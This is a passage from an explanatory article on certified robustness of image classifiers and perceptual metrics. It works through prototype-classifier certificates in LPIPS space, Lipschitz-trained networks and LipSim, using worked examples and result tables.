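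$$r < \frac{d_{\text{wrong}}^2 - d_{\text{right}}^2}{2\, \lVert w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{right}} \rVert_2}$$

If the prototypes in the example are 1.6 apart, this gives a certified distance of (2.25 − 0.64) / 3.2, or about 0.50, up from 0.35 for the same image, classifier and two distances.

The new certificate is never worse than the half-gap. The difference of squares factors into $(d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{right}})(d_{\text{wrong}} + d_{\text{right}})$, so the formula is the half-gap multiplied by the sum of the two distances and divided by the distance between the prototypes. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the prototypes can't exceed that sum, which is 2.3 here, so the result is at least the half-gap. If the prototypes were 2.3 apart, the image would lie on the line between them and both certificates would give 0.35.

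However, the nearest wrong prototype doesn't always have the nearest plane. Another wrong prototype might be 1.6 from the image and 2.4 from the right prototype, which puts its plane 0.40 from the image. The certified distance then drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The classifier has to compute the distance to every wrong prototype's plane and keep the smallest.

The improvement can be much larger than in this example. For a classifier of handwritten digits that used pixel distance, Voráček and Hein report an average certified L2 distance of 0.39 from the half-gap and 1.86 from the plane. Requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1 raised the certified average to 1.96, and the exact average was 1.99. They also re-examined an older digit classifier with a published certified accuracy of 34.4% at a distance of 1.58. An exact calculation gave 67.1% for the same classifier. A low certified accuracy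 can therefore be due to a weak proof as well as a weak classifier.

Both formulas need unsquared distances. Standard LPIPS is squared, so a proof would use its square root and measure distances between the weighted activations. This turns a standard bound of 0.3 into about 0.55. If 0.8, 1.5 and 1.6 were distances on that scale, neither certificate would cover a bound of 0.55.

### Ruling out activations that no image can have

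The halfway plane runs through the whole space of activations, but most points in that space don't correspond to any image. A proof that also covers those points gives a smaller certified distance than necessary.

In LPIPS, the vector of channels at each position has a fixed length after scaling, and the ReLUs leave no negative entries. These constraints exclude many of the impossible points.

In a toy network with one position and two channels, every image must lie on the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose an image and the right prototype are both at (1, 0), and the wrong prototype is at (0.6, 0). The halfway plane is then the vertical line where the first channel equals 0.8. The closest point on that line is (0.8, 0), which is 0.2 from the image, but no image can lie there because its length is 0.8 instead of 1. The quarter circle meets the line at (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.63 from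 the image, so the constraints more than triple the certified distance.

With real activations, finding the nearest allowed point on the plane is a hard problem, because a set of fixed-length vectors is curved. Voráček and Hein instead calculate a distance that can't be more than the true answer. Let $v = w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}$ and $b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\lVert w_{\text{wrong}} \rVert_2^2 - \lVert w_{\text{right}} \rVert_2^2)$. For $L$ layers, the certified distance against that wrong prototype is

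$$\sqrt{2L + 2 \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big( \lambda b - \sum_{l,h,w} \frac{1}{\sqrt{H_l W_l}} \big\lVert (z^l_{hw} - \lambda v^l_{hw})^+ \big\rVert_2 \Big)}$$

where the plus sign means replacing negative entries with zero. In the toy example, $b$ is −0.32 and the best λ is 2.5. The sum is then zero, and the formula gives √(2 − 1.6), or 0.63 again. The search involves only the single number λ. If it stops early, the distance may be smaller than necessary, but the proof is still valid.

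Even these constraints allow some impossible points, since AlexNet can't produce every combination of non-negative vectors of the right length. The true distance to the nearest adversarial image may therefore be larger than the certified distance.

### The CIFAR-10 result

Voráček and Hein trained the prototypes to make the certified distances large, with a cap so that a few easy images couldn't dominate. They tested the perceptual version only on CIFAR-10. The table compares this version with the two PAT classifiers of Laidlaw and colleagues.

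| Classifier | Unaltered | Under LPA | Certified within LPIPS | Under L∞ attacks of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in AlexNet's activations | 80.3% | 70.3% | 40.5% | 0% |
| PAT with AlexNet | 71.6% | 9.8% | no certificate | 28.7% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 2.1% | no certificate | 30.2% |

The text doesn't state the LPIPS distance for the 40.5%, but it is probably 0.5, because the text compares the figure directly with PAT's 9.8%, which Laidlaw and colleagues measured at that distance. If so, certified accuracy at an unsquared bound of 0.3 is at least 40.5%, because a certificate for 0.5 covers every smaller distance. It can't be higher than the 80.3% on unaltered images. Linear interpolation between 80.3% at distance 0 and 40.5% at 0.5 gives about 56%, but accuracy may not fall linearly.

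At the larger bound, the true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%, assuming LPA used the same distance. For about 30% of test images, LPA found no adversarial example, but the proof couldn't rule one out.

The prototype classifier has an advantage in this comparison because it classifies images using the same kind of activations that measure the distance. To change its answer, an attacker must make the kind of change that the bound limits. A PAT classifier is a ResNet-50, separate from the AlexNet that measures the distance, so an attacker can look for changes that affect the ResNet a lot and AlexNet very little.

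That advantage disappears under pixel bounds. The prototype classifier's accuracy fell to 49% when an attacker could change each colour value by 1 step out of 255, then to 23% at 2 steps, 2% at 4 and 0% at 8. Under L2 attacks, it fell from 51% at a distance of 0.14 to 5% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.

If the certificates and the pixel attacks were tested on the same images, at least 38.5% of those images had a certificate and were still misclassified after a change of at most 4 steps per colour value, the limit in the robin attack. The certificates are proofs, so the altered images must be outside the certified LPIPS distance. AlexNet therefore assigned a large distance to small changes in colour. Attacks on LPIPS itself had already found such overestimates, and here they also occurred in attacks on a classifier.

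Voráček and Hein conclude that it is an open question whether robustness under LPIPS carries over to other attacks. PAT's results suggest that it can, but Voráček and Hein's classifier is far more robust than PAT's under LPIPS and far less robust under pixel attacks. PAT's broader protection may therefore depend on how it trains the network as well as the distance it uses.

### Carrying a proof from activations to pixels

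Prototype classifiers can also use activations from other networks. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a small network to supply the activations and examine how far a certificate in its activation space extends in pixel space. Their theorem therefore concerns pixel distance, and they don't use LPIPS.

The theorem relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a network can stretch distances. If the constant is $L$, two images that are 1 apart in pixels are at most $L$ apart in the activations. A certificate for a distance of $r$ in the activations then guarantees that the answer stays the same within a pixel distance of $r/L$. With a certified distance of 0.35 and a constant of 2, that pixel distance is 0.175.

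The proof would also work with LPIPS in place of pixel distance if someone could prove an upper limit on how much a classifier's network stretches LPIPS distances. For Voráček and Hein's classifier the limit is 1, because its activations define the distance. An ordinary classifier would need a limit that holds for every image within the bound, which is much harder to find.

Khan and colleagues only encourage the limit during training, by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the activations move too far. At their chosen setting, 25% of the sampled pairs of handwritten digits still exceeded the limit, as did 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. On CIFAR-10 the average stretch was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target of 0.032. An attacker would look for the direction of greatest stretch, which random noise is unlikely to find. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their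 robustness as empirical, not certified.

On digits, the classifier that combined prototypes with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 0.2, while the accuracy of the classifiers without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to fool the prototype classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

Lowering the Lipschitz constant $L$ also brings the prototypes and images closer together, which shrinks $r$, so it doesn't automatically give a larger guarantee either.

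### LipSim proves something about the metric

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds the limit into the network instead. Every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. A chain of such layers has the same property, so no sampling is necessary. The network turns each image into a vector $f(x)$ of length one, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

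For a pixel change δ to the first image, LipSim guarantees that

$$|d(x_1 + \delta, x_2) - d(x_1, x_2)| \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

For vectors of length one, the cosine is the dot product $f(x_1)^\top f(x_2)$, so adding $\delta$ to $x_1$ changes the distance by $|(f(x_1 + \delta) - f(x_1))^\top f(x_2)|$. The vector $f(x_1 + \delta) - f(x_1)$ is no longer than $\delta$, and $f(x_2)$ has length one, so the change can't be larger than the length of $\delta$.

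When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same photograph, the identity relating cosines to squared distances gives a tighter limit, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$. A pixel change with an L2 norm of 1 therefore moves an image at most 0.5 from its original in LipSim. Ghazanfari and colleagues found changes of the same size that moved images an average of about 0.6 in DreamSim, the metric LipSim was trained to imitate.

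LipSim proves that a small pixel change has a small effect on the metric. A defender using a perceptual bound, however, has to consider every image that the metric rates as close to the original, including images with large pixel changes. LipSim's guarantee doesn't limit how different those images can look, and it doesn't involve an image classifier.

LipSim does certify one kind of decision, namely which of two images, A or B, is closer to a reference image. It uses the same halfway-plane method, with A and B as the prototypes. The certified pixel distance is the difference between the two images' LipSim distances from the reference, divided by the straight-line distance between the vectors for A and B. For example, if A is at distance 0.2 from the reference, B is at 0.5, and their vectors are 0.6 apart, no change to the reference image with an L2 length below 0.5 can make B the closer one.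 The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot alter A or B.

The table gives results on NIGHT, a dataset of such choices made by people. Training with a larger margin pushes the two distances further apart. A choice counts as certified if LipSim's answer matches the human one and provably continues to match.

| Training margin | Agreement, no attack | Certified at L2 of 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
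|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

These changes are small. Spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image, an L2 distance of 0.42 changes each colour value by less than a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. The robin attack's limit allows an L2 distance of about 6.

LipSim was much more robust against an actual attack than the certificates can guarantee. The version that agreed with people on 85.6% of choices before the attack still agreed on 82.9% after an attack with an L2 distance of 0.5, while DreamSim fell from 96.2% to 46.3%. As with the prototype classifier, LipSim's true robustness lies between the certified level and the level measured under attack.

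Other researchers have certified perceptual metrics with randomized smoothing, which runs many noisy copies of an image through the network and uses the centre of the results. Ghazanfari and colleagues say these methods are slow and give loose guarantees. The guarantees are loose partly because many perceptual metrics, including standard LPIPS, violate the triangle inequality, so the proof has to use a weaker substitute.

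### The step that rests on experiment

Each of these proofs applies only to the distance defined in its own formula. An LPIPS certificate guarantees robustness to invisible changes only if every invisible change falls within the certified distance. That is a claim about human eyesight and every possible image, and no calculation on AlexNet's activations can establish it.

Experiments can make such a claim more or less believable. The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues supports using LPIPS as a rough guide for familiar attacks, but a certificate at 0.3 doesn't cover faint changes with larger LPIPS distances. It also protects against any plainly visible change whose AlexNet-based LPIPS distance is within 0.3, which a defender who cares only about invisible changes doesn't need.

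LipSim has the same limitation. It is provably stable under small pixel changes, but its 83–86% agreement with people was measured on one dataset, not proved.

### Accuracy and scale

Certified classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images than normally trained ones. The perceptual prototype classifier scored 80.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for the normally trained classifier of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is still much better than the 49.2% reached by prototypes that use pixel distance. Giving LipSim a provable limit lowered its agreement with people by more than ten points compared with DreamSim.

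Stricter enforcement can reduce accuracy far more. When Khan and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty from 1 to 100, accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%, and 13% of the sampled pairs still broke the limit.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for prototypes. Voráček and Hein report that training took a few hours on a laptop and that computing certified L2 distances for all 10,000 test digits took 33 seconds. Exact calculation took about half a second per digit, whereas for neural networks it is practical only when they are very small.

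The perceptual classifier would need much more memory for larger images and more classes. At 224 pixels, each prototype has about 485,000 numbers, which take up roughly 2 megabytes at the usual precision. One prototype for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 2 gigabytes, but 400 per class, the number used for digits, would take nearly 800 gigabytes. Voráček and Hein did not test the classifier on ImageNet, so it is unknown how many prototypes it would need there or how accurate it would be.
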